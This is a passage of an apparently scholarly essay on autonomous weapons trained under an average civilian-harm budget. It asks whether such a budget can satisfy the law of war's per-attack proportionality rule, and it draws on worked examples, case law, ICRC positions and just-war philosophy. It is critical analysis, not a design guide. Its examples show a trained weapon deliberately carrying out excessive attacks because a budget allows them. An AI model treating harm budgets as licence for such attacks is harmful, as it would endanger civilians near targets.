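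If this method were applied to the original four opportunities, with one update per mission and a step size of 0.1, whether the weapon attacked a target of kind D would depend partly on how many people it had killed recently. Suppose λ is 1.95 when D appears. The weapon attacks, and if ten people die, λ rises to 2.85. Later missions lower λ by about 0.025 on average, so the weapon does not attack D again for roughly 34 missions, until λ is back at 2.

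### Totals under an average limit and a per-attack rule

A weapon that followed the lawyer's judgement would attack A, B and C whenever they arose, but never D. With all four kinds equally likely, it would earn 6 points and cause 0.75 expected deaths per mission. The best policy under an average limit of 1 earns 6.5 points and causes 1 expected death per mission. Over 1,000 missions, that policy gains 500 more points of advantage and causes 250 more expected deaths, all from attacks on D.

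That policy meets the average limit but breaks the per-attack rule. The reverse can also happen. If the average limit is 0.5, the lawful policy exceeds it by half, even though none of its attacks is excessive.

The per-attack rule does not cap total deaths. If every mission offered C, a weapon could lawfully cause two expected deaths per mission for as long as the missions continued. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) treats the restriction to single, concrete attacks as a strength, because it stops a state from weighing civilian harm against the aims of a whole war. But the restriction also leaves cumulative harm unlimited, so an armed force that wanted to reduce total deaths could reasonably adopt an average limit in addition to the legal rule.

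### Markov's inequality

Suppose an inspector knows only that a weapon causes at most *d* deaths per mission on average. Missions with *k* or more deaths add at least *k* times their frequency to that average, so

P(at least *k* deaths in a mission) ≤ *d*/*k*.

This is Markov's inequality, and it requires only that the number of deaths is never negative. With *d* = 1, at most one mission in ten can have ten or more deaths, and at most one in a hundred can have a hundred or more. The average alone gives no tighter bound, because a weapon that kills *k* people with probability *d*/*k*, and otherwise nobody, reaches this one exactly.

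The inequality also holds for the deaths expected from each attack, which matter more for proportionality than the deaths that actually result. The mixture of 75% A and 25% D reaches this version of the bound. The weapon attacks D in 40% of a quarter of missions, so exactly one mission in ten includes an attack with ten expected deaths.

The probability in Markov's inequality applies before anyone knows which targets will appear. For people living near a target of kind D, the relevant probability is that of an attack once such a target appears. If a kind of opportunity arises in a share *p* of missions and an attack on it has *h* expected deaths, the budget lets the weapon attack at most a share *d*/(*p* × *h*) of those opportunities. For D, with *p* = 0.25, this is 40%. If *p* is 0.1 or less, the formula gives 100% or more, so the budget permits an attack every time. An average limit therefore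 gives the least protection to people in rare situations. It also does not restrict the size of a single attack, because one with a thousand expected deaths can fit a budget of 1 if the opportunity arises in no more than one mission in a thousand.

### Whether proportionality also implies a price

A defender of average limits could reply that the law also allows lives to be traded for advantage. An officer who attacks C but refuses D accepts a death for three points of advantage but not for two, so the least advantage that officer requires per death must lie between two and three points. On this view, λ only makes explicit a threshold that every proportionality judgement contains.

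The reply is partly right, and states raised a related worry when they negotiated the Protocol. Sari recounts in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* that several states opposed any rule on proportionality because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Others answered that a complete ban on incidental harm was unrealistic where civilians and military objectives were close together. The negotiators agreed on the rule after making it subject to duties of precaution. Under the law they adopted, military advantage can justify some civilian deaths.

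But the officer's implied price comes from judging the attack itself. If opportunities of kind A became more common, an officer applying the rule would have no reason to change the decision about D. Under an average limit, the share of D opportunities attacked ranged from 0% to 100% while D stayed the same.

Legal judgements also need not fit any single price. Suppose the lawyer would allow an attack worth four points with two expected deaths but would still reject D. Both offer two points per expected death, so no value of λ would require the smaller attack and rule out D. Designers could give large numbers of deaths more weight, for example by squaring expected deaths before averaging. The smaller attack would then count as 4 and D as 100, so a single price could separate them. But the budget would still set that price, and a slack budget would still make it zero.

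There is also no agreed weight for civilian harm that designers could build into a reward. In a study from the Israel Democracy Institute, experts and members of the public considered two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. According to the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University (CFHU), the participants included 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 American and Israeli officers. The experts disagreed with one another, and the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the American ones. Two scenarios cannot show how much people disagree across all attacks, and people who disagree about hard cases may still agree about extreme ones.

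Sari describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on the civilian harm that an attack may be expected to cause. Setting the ceiling involves weighing, since it is higher for attacks with a greater military advantage. Unlike a price under a budget, however, the ceiling is specific to each attack, and harm avoided in one attack creates no allowance for the next. Staying below the ceiling does not by itself make the harm lawful. The ICRC explains that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimize it and did not expect it to be excessive.

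If the price λ is positive, training favors reducing harm below the ceiling, but only when the reduction in the penalty exceeds the points lost. Suppose a weapon can destroy a radar at once, for eight points and one expected death, or wait until a passer-by has left, for 7.5 points and no deaths. At λ = 2, waiting scores higher, by 7.5 to 6. At λ = 0, attacking at once scores half a point more, so the weapon attacks and kills the passer-by.

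Legal and economic writing makes a similar distinction between prices and sanctions. Living Economics, a teaching site, defines a price as a cost for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a punishment for doing what is forbidden. Someone who treats a fine for drunk driving as the price of a convenient journey has misunderstood the rule. Migotti (2015), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices and rejects the view that both serve essentially to attach costs to actions.

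That view may be wrong about fines, but it accurately describes the Lagrangian penalty. The training program subtracts a number from the reward and cannot separately represent that an attack is forbidden. Designers could set λ at 2.5 by hand, which would stop the attacks on D and keep those on A, B and C. But this would replace the budget, and its assurance about average harm, with a fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage that the law has never set.

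## What counts as one attack, and whether harm can be offset between attacks

A lawyer who denies that an average limit can satisfy the proportionality rule might argue as follows:

1. The rule applies to each attack separately.
2. An attack is a limited event, much smaller than the set of missions over which designers take the average.
3. An average limit allows restraint on some missions to make up for excessive harm on others.
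4. A weapon can therefore stay within its average limit and still carry out attacks that the rule forbids.

The claim about averages follows from arithmetic. In the four-opportunity example, the best policy met its limit while attacking D one time in ten. The first two premises depend on what "attack" means. If a whole campaign could count as one attack, commanders could lawfully offset heavy civilian harm in one place with military gains in another, and an average over many missions would be much more like the legal test.

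### The attack as a whole

Article 49(1) of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or in defence. Taken literally, this could cover a single rifle shot. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) quotes a commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf that reads the word more broadly, as the coordinated violence of a military formation engaged in a specific operation. They add that a sniper acting alone or a single bomber can also carry out an attack.

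Ten states, among them Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge military advantage by the attack as a whole, not by isolated parts of it. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, have made similar statements. According to Gisel, the ICRC's 1987 commentary treats the declarations as redundant, because one can judge a concerted attack in many places only as a whole.

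The usual example is the deception that preceded the Normandy landings. In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais, mainly to make the Germans expect a landing there. Each raid brought little advantage on its own, but the raids could be very valuable as part of the landing in Normandy.

Gillard treats a single act as the attack as a whole unless its advantage depends on other acts, in which case the commander should assess the entire operation. For example, destroying one anti-aircraft site may be useful only if others nearby are destroyed too. Gillard insists on assessing advantage and harm over the same set of acts. Otherwise an attacker could count the advantage of the whole operation but only the civilians killed in one raid.

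Suppose four anti-aircraft sites protect a city, and aircraft can get through only if all four are destroyed, which would be worth 40 points of advantage. Attacks on three of the sites would kill no civilians, and the attack on the fourth would kill six. Judged alone, the fourth attack gains nothing, so six deaths would clearly be excessive. On Gillard's test, the commander instead weighs the 40 points against the six deaths. This is a kind of offsetting, since three harmless strikes help justify a harmful one, but they do so because the advantage depends on all four. Three harmless strikes on another front the week before would not help justify the six deaths.

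Lawyers disagree about how large an attack as a whole can be. Gisel cites one author, Neuman, who holds that the relevant advantage is the advantage of the whole military campaign. Others hold that the attack must be an operation with defined limits, and the experts at the 2016 meeting took this view. Some of them warned that an attacker must consider what the attack contributes to victory, not the value of victory itself, which would seem to outweigh any amount of civilian harm. The experts also rejected the idea that the damage done over a whole campaign could affect how a particular attack is judged.

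The case law and treaties on war crimes are less clear. At the trial of the Bosnian Serb commander Stanislav Galić, the prosecution asked the judges to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately. The judges did so at least for the shelling of a football tournament, where they found the expected civilian harm excessive although many soldiers were present. The statute of the International Criminal Court, however, refers to the "overall" military advantage. Some scholars think this word allows looking at the larger operation, but the ICRC told the states preparing the court's rules that the word could not change the existing law.

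An attack can be larger than one strike, but on the prevailing view it is smaller than a campaign. Even the broader readings give little support to an average limit, because the missions in the average usually have no common purpose. They take place on different days and in different places, and many exist only in a simulator. The average also includes missions in which the weapon does not fire, and these lower it. Such missions contribute no advantage to any operation, so they would not help to justify a strike even if lawyers pooled all the strikes in a campaign.

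Even on Neuman's reading, an average limit would fall short because it caps harm without comparing it with what the campaign achieves. A British estimate made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq also lacked that comparison. Van den Boogaard (2019) recounts in *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* that the Ministry of Defence used earlier operations over Iraq to estimate that an air campaign would kill about 150 civilians and injure 500. The ministry noted that it would need more detailed estimates case by case, since it had not yet defined the targets well enough. Van den Boogaard considers such a forecast worthless unless someone then weighs it against the military gain.

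### Activation as the attack

Autonomous weapons could also bring averages into the legal test. In its position paper, the ICRC raises the possibility that if a weapon can strike several times, the whole operation after activation might count as one attack. Because the commander does not know which strikes will follow, the natural estimate of expected harm would then be an average over the possible strikes, weighted by probability.

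Suppose a commander sends a weapon into a valley to destroy one rocket launcher, worth 10 points of military advantage. There is a 90% chance that the launcher it finds will stand alone and a 10% chance that the launcher will stand beside houses, where a strike would kill ten people. The weapon strikes in either case, so the expected advantage is 10 points and the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Many lawyers might accept one death for that advantage but reject a strike they knew would kill ten.

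Under this reading, an average is legally relevant, but it differs from the one the designers limited. The commander must estimate harm using what is known about this valley. If half the launchers there stand beside houses, the expected number of deaths is five, even if the weapon averaged one death per mission in the designers' simulator. The commander must also compare that estimate with the advantage of this operation. Complying with a harm budget does not require this comparison.

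The ICRC rejects this reading. In its view, each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, with one strike or several at once, it carries out a separate attack, even though all of these attacks begin at activation. The ICRC therefore demands that every possible strike be lawful. In the valley, the chance of finding an isolated launcher would not excuse the strike beside the houses. The commander would have to use another means of attack or prevent that strike, perhaps by keeping the weapon away from the inhabited part of the valley.

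The ICRC's reasons support different parts of this position. Humans must make the legal assessment, and activation is their last chance to make it before the weapon acts by itself. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers landmines, similarly applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. Both points concern when an attack begins, so someone who counts the whole activation as one attack could accept them. To argue that each strike is a separate attack, the ICRC relies on the definition in Article 49, under which each strike is an act of violence. But the states' declarations show that several acts of violence can form one attack when commanders assess proportionality.

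The ICRC's account of when strikes belong together is the most likely to settle the matter. Under that account, the answer depends on how the strikes are related, for example on whether they are meant to destroy a single military objective made up of several parts. The ICRC gives the example of an armed force that launches loitering weapons, which circle an area until they find a target, against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. When assessing each strike on a radar, the force may consider what the strike contributes to the whole attack. If the strikes are not related in this way, it must assess the advantage of each one separately.

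The ICRC's approach differs slightly from Gillard's. With the four anti-aircraft sites, Gillard would have the commander add up the harm and the advantage of all four strikes. The ICRC assesses each strike separately and uses the larger attack only to judge the strike's advantage. It offers no method for dividing 40 points among four strikes that are useless without one another. Both approaches group strikes by what they jointly achieve. A shared activation is not enough, because one activation can release unrelated strikes.

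Counting the activation as the attack would also let a commander turn ten unrelated attacks into one by leaving the weapon active for ten hours instead of activating it ten times for an hour each. Oddly, whether a strike on a particular house was lawful could then depend on how often someone had switched the weapon on.

The ICRC's position is also hard to apply literally, because requiring every possible strike to be lawful might rule out any weapon. Even a guided bomb has a small chance of hitting the wrong house, and attackers ordinarily allow for this by discounting the possible deaths because they are unlikely. The valley case differs because the uncertainty is about which strike the weapon will carry out, rather than where a chosen strike will land, and the strike beside the houses would go exactly as designed. This difference supports the ICRC when the harmful strike has a one-in-ten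 chance of happening, but it is less persuasive at one in a million. The ICRC names no probability below which a commander may disregard a foreseeable strike.

### Harm that accumulates over many attacks

Other critics of the law make the opposite complaint, that the proportionality rule pays too little attention to the total harm from multiple attacks. In January 2000, a trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested in paragraph 526 of its *Kupreškić* judgment that repeated attacks, most of which fall in a "grey area between indisputable legality and unlawfulness", might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect.

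Gillard finds little support for the suggestion and lists among its critics the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor. Gillard also objects that individually lawful attacks could break the rule when considered together. On this view, repeated heavy harm is a reason to ask whether the attacker took the required precautions.

The tribunal's remark is easier to defend as a point about evidence. Suppose an army carries out 20 doubtful attacks, each with an independent 30% chance of being unlawful. The chance that all 20 were lawful is 0.7²⁰, which is less than one in a thousand. An investigator could be almost sure that the army had broken the law without knowing which attacks were unlawful. This requires no rule about totals, because the cases together only show that some individual judgements were probably wrong. The calculation fails if the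 same doubt affects every attack. If all 20 depend on one disputed reading of the law, for instance, there may still be a 70% chance that all were lawful.

According to van den Boogaard, the committee on the NATO bombing noted that NATO aircraft had flown 10,484 strike sorties and that about 500 civilians had died, roughly one for every 21 sorties. The committee decided that these totals did not indicate a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties, either directly or incidentally. Van den Boogaard observes that it did not explain what standard it had used. The committee also looked into incidents in which three or more civilians appeared to have died, so it did not rely on the low overall figure to judge every attack.

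Officials have also used an overall ratio to defend a war. JURIST reports that in December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, called a ratio of two Palestinian civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". It acknowledges that Conricus may have meant the proportionality of the war as an act of self-defence, which is a separate legal question. The ratio is weak evidence about individual attacks. If 100 attacks killed 100 fighters and 200 civilians, each might have killed one fighter and two civilians, or 99 might have killed one fighter each and no civilians, while the last killed one fighter and 200 civilians.

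Lubell and Cohen (2020), in *Strategic Proportionality*, argue that total harm needs its own legal test. The law on when states may resort to force also requires proportionality, but lawyers often apply that requirement only to the start of a war and only to wars between states. Once fighting has begun, the rule on individual attacks applies instead, and it sets no cap on total deaths. They cite Israel's position that the law does not require it to assess total civilian casualties from its operations in Gaza as long as it can justify each operation.

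Lubell and Cohen propose that leaders on all sides should keep weighing the overall expected harm of a conflict against its legitimate strategic aims. This "strategic proportionality" would also apply in civil wars and to armed groups. They find an early version of the idea in the work of the theologian Francisco Suárez, who wrote in the seventeenth century that belligerents must observe due proportion when beginning a war, while fighting it and after winning it. They argue that their principle should be law, if it is not already, and that it would apply alongside the proportionality rule for attacks.

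The proposal covers some kinds of harm that are hard to attribute to one attack, such as mental illness, which often results from long exposure to war. Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, raise a similar problem. A state that has not joined the treaty banning them might be able to justify each use, but the long-term effect of many uses could still be a reason to give them up.

The existing rule covers some accumulated harm. If nine strikes have left a city with one working power station, an attacker considering a tenth strike on that station must count the hospital patients who would foreseeably die without electricity.

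A £1.5 million research project led by the University of Essex is looking for ways to limit cumulative harm. The University of Oxford, a partner in the project, says the law has a "blind spot" for deaths that accumulate over many attacks and for the indirect effects of prolonged conflict, such as social trauma and economic decline.

However, it is dangerous to weigh strategic aims when judging proportionality. JURIST reports that some Israeli officials defended higher civilian casualties under humanitarian law by arguing that the state's survival was at stake. If that argument entered the assessment of individual attacks, it could justify almost anything. Lubell and Cohen avoid this by making their strategic test an additional requirement, so the importance of a war can never excuse an attack that is disproportionate in itself. The test may still do little to restrain a government whose leaders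 believe they are fighting for survival.

### An average limit as an additional rule

An armed force could add an average limit to the law in the same way. The designers would look for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet two requirements:

C(π) ≤ *d*, and no attack is disproportionate.

Since a policy must meet both the harm budget and the proportionality rule, the budget can only narrow the set of policies that the rule allows. Harm would still be offset, but only between lawful attacks. If the budget were too small for all of them, the weapon would skip one lawful attack and carry out another, which the proportionality rule would allow. The difficult part would be putting that rule into a form that a training program can use.

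The law allows an armed force to adopt such an average limit as policy. Several experts in Gisel's report thought that military policies could protect civilians better than the law alone, because policies may be stricter than the law but never weaker. Commanders can make them binding through orders and rules of engagement. Other experts replied that an armed force can change its policies but cannot exempt itself from the proportionality rule. It could therefore drop an average limit when a war became more difficult.

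People might also treat the number as the whole test. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that relying too heavily on computational models can displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Dorsey is writing about software that helps people choose targets, but a harm budget could have a similar effect. If a weapon had used only half of its budget, an officer might see that as a reason to approve a doubtful attack, although the unused half does not affect whether the attack is lawful.

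An average limit also would not do everything that Lubell and Cohen want. At 0.5 deaths per mission, 200 missions cause 100 expected deaths and 2,000 missions cause 1,000. The average is the same, but the strategic question may be very different. To limit the total, an armed force would also have to limit the number of missions, and its leaders would still have to ask whether the war's aims justified that total.

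The usual training method also misses harm that builds up across missions, because each simulated mission starts afresh. If every mission begins with all of a city's power stations working, training never includes a case where destroying one more would shut down the hospitals. The recorded harm from each strike would then be small, and the average would stay within its limit however many power stations the weapon destroyed in a real war. To count this harm, the designers would have to carry damage over from one simulated mission to the next.

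## The moral case for and against offsetting harm between attacks

Under the law, restraint in one attack does not excuse excessive harm in another. But this rule could be wrong, and if offsetting harm between attacks saved lives, that would be a serious moral reason to allow it.

### What restraint elsewhere does for the victims

Suppose a weapon is limited to an average of five deaths per opportunity to attack, and it finds two enemy trucks in villages far apart. In the first village it holds its fire and nobody dies. In the second it destroys the truck and kills ten people, far too many for one truck. The average is five, so the weapon has stayed within its limit, but sparing the first village did nothing for the ten people killed in the second.

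It would be different if the same person bore the harm and received the benefit. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later. Philosophers use the phrase "separateness of persons" for the point that a gain to one person does not compensate another for a loss. John Rawls used this point to argue against utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, whoever receives it.

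McMahan (2016) argues in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* that if military action costs some civilians money but also brings them economic gains, equal gains may be enough to offset the losses. If the gains go to other people, they must be substantially greater than the harm. The separateness of persons therefore makes offsetting harder to justify but does not rule it out. Any attack that lawfully kills a bystander already imposes a loss on one person for the sake of others, so those who object to averaging harm need a further reason not to count restraint in other attacks.

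One such reason is that proportionality, as McMahan describes it, compares the bad effects an act causes with the bad effects it prevents. The attack on the second village did not protect the first from anyone else, since the only threat to the first village was the weapon itself. Similarly, a driver who stops for one pedestrian may not then hit the next. The same reasoning applies if the first village escapes attack only because the weapon used up its harm budget in the second. The end of the weapon's own threat to the first village does not count as a benefit to be weighed against ten deaths.

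Another form of the objection comes from contractualism, a family of moral theories that require an action to be justifiable to each person it affects. An officer could tell people near a target that the ammunition inside would have killed many others. They might reject this reason, but it is at least a reason for the attack that endangers them. The fact that another attack killed nobody gives them no reason for this one.

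Once risk is considered, however, contractualism can also support averages. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes a version that measures each person's claim by what a policy offers them before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Suppose 10,000 civilians are all equally likely to be near any kind of target, and 100 of them would die under a rule applied to each attack, compared with 80 under an average limit. The average limit lowers everyone's risk from 1% to 0.8%, so all 10,000 have reason to prefer it, even though some will die in attacks that the other rule would have forbidden.

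The argument's weak point is its assumption that people face equal risk. People who live beside a command post cannot easily exchange places with people who live beside an isolated radar. In the earlier example with four kinds of opportunity, all the excessive attacks fell on people near targets of kind D. A rule that refused such attacks would have made these people safer, regardless of its effect on average harm.

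*On Ex Ante Contractualism* rejects the view it describes, arguing that its implications are very hard for contractualists to accept. It favours judging risky decisions ex post, by how they turn out for people. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* takes a position between the two, discounting a person's complaint when there is a real chance that the harm will not occur, but not merely because the decision-maker doesn't know whom it will affect. On this view, people who live beside the next target would not have a weaker complaint just because the planner doesn't know which houses are there.

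### The fewer-deaths argument

The case for average limits is much stronger if the alternative is a force that makes mistakes. Suppose soldiers facing the same four kinds of opportunity try to judge each attack properly. They carry out all the lawful attacks, but one time in five they mistake D for something less dangerous and attack it. The table compares the soldiers with the weapon trained under an average limit of one death per mission, and with a weapon that never attacks D, over 1,000 missions.

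| Force | Attacks on D | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who misjudge D one time in five | 50 | 1,250 |
| Weapon under an average limit of 1 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Weapon that never attacks D | 0 | 750 |

If the armed force sent the soldiers instead of the average-limited weapon, 250 more civilians would die, and the people near targets of kind D would face twice as many excessive attacks. An objector who speaks for those people has to explain why they should prefer the soldiers.

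The best-known argument of this sort comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who predicted in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could come to behave more ethically in battle than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors and combine information from more sources in the time available. It would not feel fear or anger, and it need not share the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs. That tendency may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin added that robots working alongside soldiers could report abuses the soldiers committed.

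Arkin's evidence about soldiers came largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought that civilians were owed dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

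These figures show that human conduct is a poor ideal, but they provide little evidence about proportionality. A soldier who kicks a prisoner is not misjudging how many people a bomb will kill. Removing anger would not necessarily improve such estimates, though better sensors might. The paper also had no comparable record for machines. Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed, and listed target discrimination and the translation of law into usable instructions among its unsolved problems.

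Arkin nevertheless drew a practical test from the argument. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* sets the threshold for accepting the technology at causing fewer civilian casualties than soldiers do. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, there might be a "moral imperative" to use machines that meet the law's standards better than people do. In a published exchange on whether to ban such weapons, Arkin called the existing level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but recommended limiting the weapons to specialized missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers.

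None of this requires offsetting. Arkin used total casualties to decide whether to field robots at all, but he wanted their every response to stay within defined ethical limits. In the table, the soldiers' record is a reason to replace them with the average-limited weapon, but not to let that weapon attack D. If the weapon can tell D from the other kinds, its designers could instead make it refuse D, which would save another 250 lives.

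A defender of averages can answer that the third weapon may not exist. Engineers might be able to show that a weapon's average harm is low but not ensure that it never carries out an excessive attack. The choice would then be between the weapons in the first two rows.

Many philosophers would still object because they think some moral rules are constraints. A constraint forbids a kind of act even when committing it once would prevent others from committing it more often. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of neglecting one's own children so that more children elsewhere receive loving care. People who accept such duties think they must first avoid their own wrongdoing, whatever the effect on the total. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* extends the point to a single person over time, so that someone may not tell a lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally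 wrong lies later.

This settles the matter for an officer considering one excessive attack to prevent two. Its implications are less clear for an officer choosing between the soldiers and the weapon, since either choice will foreseeably lead to some excessive attacks. The remaining difference is that the soldiers attack D by mistake, while the weapon attacks it with an accurate estimate of ten deaths. An armed force that approves the weapon adopts a policy that includes attacks it recognizes as excessive. That difference matters morally, but it does not help the additional people who would die if the force sent soldiers. The fewer-deaths argument therefore carries some weight as long as no weapon of the third kind is available, and it gives designers a strong reason to build one.

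Some critics object to autonomous weapons however few people they kill. *Robots and Respect* reviews two rounds of the debate between Arkin and his opponents. It finds the theoretical basis for calling the weapons evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. This objection would also rule out the weapon that never attacks D, so it is not specific to averages.

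### Allowances for killing in just-war theory

Philosophers who write about just wars have debated something close to a harm budget. *Proportionality and Time* (McMahan, 2015) describes a war whose just cause could justify killing up to 1,000 innocent people as a side effect. Early evidence suggests that the war can succeed within that limit, but it kills 1,000 without achieving anything. New evidence then shows that the war could succeed if it killed 500 more. On what McMahan calls the Quota View, the war has reached its limit and must stop, even if winning would kill only one more person. On the Prospective View, which McMahan defends, only the future counts, so the war may continue.

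The main argument for the Prospective View is based on a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Suppose it would be proportionate to kill two people to save the five, but not three. The bystander pulls the switch, which malfunctions and kills two people nearby. After repairing it, the bystander can still save the five by killing the one, which would bring the total killed to three. A second bystander who arrived then would only have to choose between one death and five, and McMahan sees no reason why the first bystander's choice should be different.

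If past killings do not count against the next attack, it is hard to see why past restraint should count in its favour. The Quota View does make earlier harm relevant, but it hardly supports an average limit any better. It permits a certain amount of harm in pursuit of one just cause, but a weapon's budget pools harm across missions whatever they achieve, and applies to either side in a war. McMahan argues that only impartially good effects can morally justify harming innocent people. Military advantage for a side with unjust aims is not such an effect, so that side would be permitted almost no harm to innocent people. McMahan would still keep the legal rule roughly as it is, because the law cannot yet give combatants reliable guidance on which side is just.

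Lazar's *Moral Sunk Costs* (2018) uses another trolley case to show an awkward consequence of the Prospective View. Each pull of a lever has a 50% chance of stopping the trolley safely. Otherwise the trolley kills one person on a loop and comes round again towards the five, and someone else takes the victim's place. If one pull is proportionate, the Prospective View permits every later pull too, however many people have died. The Quota View errs in the opposite direction, because it would forbid a second pull after the first had killed someone, even if the chance of a safe stop were 99.9%.

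Lazar proposes a Discount View, in which the reasons for pursuing a goal weaken as failed attempts kill more people, but never fall below a certain minimum. Under this view, it would always be acceptable to take a very small risk to save five people, but not to repeat a large one endlessly.

The Discount View works somewhat like the multiplier in the weapon described earlier, which rises after the weapon kills people and makes it less likely to attack for a while. But that multiplier rises even when the deaths occurred in unrelated attacks, and it falls again after enough missions with little or no harm. On the Discount View, past deaths count against further attempts at the same goal, and harmless missions elsewhere do not restore the reasons for pursuing it.

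In all these cases "expected" harm is itself an average, but Lazar averages only over the possible outcomes of the act in question, which excludes what will happen in other villages.

### Many small risks

Judging each act separately causes problems when the agent does not know whether an act is wrong. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their best-known case, as Tarsney recounts it, two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots the skier first. The shooter may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill a skier who is unaware of the danger, and cannot tell which kind each skier is.

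Requiring certainty would forbid shooting in almost any case. A natural alternative is to permit shooting if the probability that the skier is innocent is below some threshold, say 10%. Suppose there are two skiers, and each independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both seems forbidden.

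The gap widens quickly with the number of attacks. If each of 100 attacks has an independent 1% chance of being forbidden by the rules, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 63%. For 1,000 attacks, it is over 99.99%. To keep that chance to 10% across 1,000 attacks, the risk for each attack could be no more than about one in 9,500.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows why a limit on the whole series is unattractive. Suppose the accepted threshold for conviction is a 10% chance of innocence, but courts convict only when the chance is a thousandth of that, or one in 10,000. Over a million such convictions, about 100 innocent people would still go to prison, so the limit would rule out practically any large system of criminal justice. It would also make the standard of proof depend on other cases. One jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, and another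 99% sure because it had already convicted someone on weaker evidence. An average harm limit has the same defect, because it makes the treatment of one village depend on what happened in others.

Tarsney replies to Jackson and Smith that the shooter makes two choices and that each must meet the threshold separately. Constraints apply to particular choices, so there is no further test for the pair. This holds even if the shooter could hit both skiers with one bullet, because the shooter can still choose separately whether each lives or dies. But if the shooter can only hit both with one bullet or spare both, there is just one choice, and the combined risk of 15% counts against it. Tarsney accepts that it is very counterintuitive to permit killing both skiers only when the shooter could shoot them separately.

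Autonomous weapons give this odd case practical importance. A commander who orders 100 strikes one by one makes 100 choices, each with a 1% risk, while a commander who activates a weapon that will make 100 strikes, and cannot stop them individually, makes one choice with a 63% risk. On Tarsney's account, the first commander could be within a 10% threshold and the second far above it, even if the targets and victims were identical. Giving the second commander a way to veto individual strikes would restore the separate choices.

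The level of the threshold is also hard to justify. Tarsney derives one from a principle called stochastic dominance, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone would rather watch a game but may have promised to help a friend. The principle rules out watching the game once the probability that they promised reaches 50%. At 49%, watching the game has the better chance of a good afternoon with no broken promise, so the principle alone no longer rules it out. Tarsney concedes that 50% is far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person. It is surely also far too lax for a strike that might kill one, so the principle sets at most a minimum level of caution.

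Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defended thresholds against Jackson and Smith differently, by tying them to what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to an 8% risk of wrongful death but has no complaint about the risk to the other skier. Since nobody's own risk exceeds 10%, shooting both is permissible and the paradox disappears. In a long war, this view would permit thousands of attacks with a small risk to each person, even though some would almost certainly turn out to be wrong. It would still limit repeated attacks on the same people, because two independent 8% risks to one person combine to about 15%.

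Huemer objects that limiting each person's risk can favour spreading danger over reducing it. In his example, a soldier can end a just war in one of three ways. The first is to shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The second is to bomb a building of 500 people who have a 10% chance of all being innocent. The third is to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people. A 10% limit forbids only the first. It allows the third, even though the deaths are certain, because nobody knows in advance which city will be destroyed, so each resident's risk is only 10%.

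A randomizing weapon could pass the same way. Suppose 40 people live beside a target of kind D and a strike would kill ten of them. Each resident has a 25% chance of dying if the weapon strikes, but if it strikes only one time in ten, the risk beforehand is 2.5%, well below 10%. It would be better to assess the risk after the random choice, because the chance that the weapon might not have struck does nothing to justify the strike. But even then, if the ten deaths fell among 1,000 residents, each person's risk from the strike would be only 1%, and the strike would be no less excessive. A limit on individual risk can therefore supplement a judgement about the number of deaths but cannot replace it.

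Another option is to drop the threshold and give each possible wrong a finite weight, multiplied by its probability. Huemer favours this, and Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, also considers decision theory more promising than a threshold for judging killings under uncertainty. Tarsney replies that this approach gives up most of what makes moral constraints distinctive, because a large enough benefit could then justify anything.

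Judging each attack by its expected values does remove the paradox, at least if the weights are fixed and the goods and weighted harms simply add up. When every attack has more expected good than weighted expected harm, so does the series. The reverse does not hold, since three attacks that score +2, +2 and −3 total +1 even though the third fails. Someone can therefore judge each attack by its expected values, and accept that a series of justified attacks is justified, without accepting that a good total justifies every attack in it.

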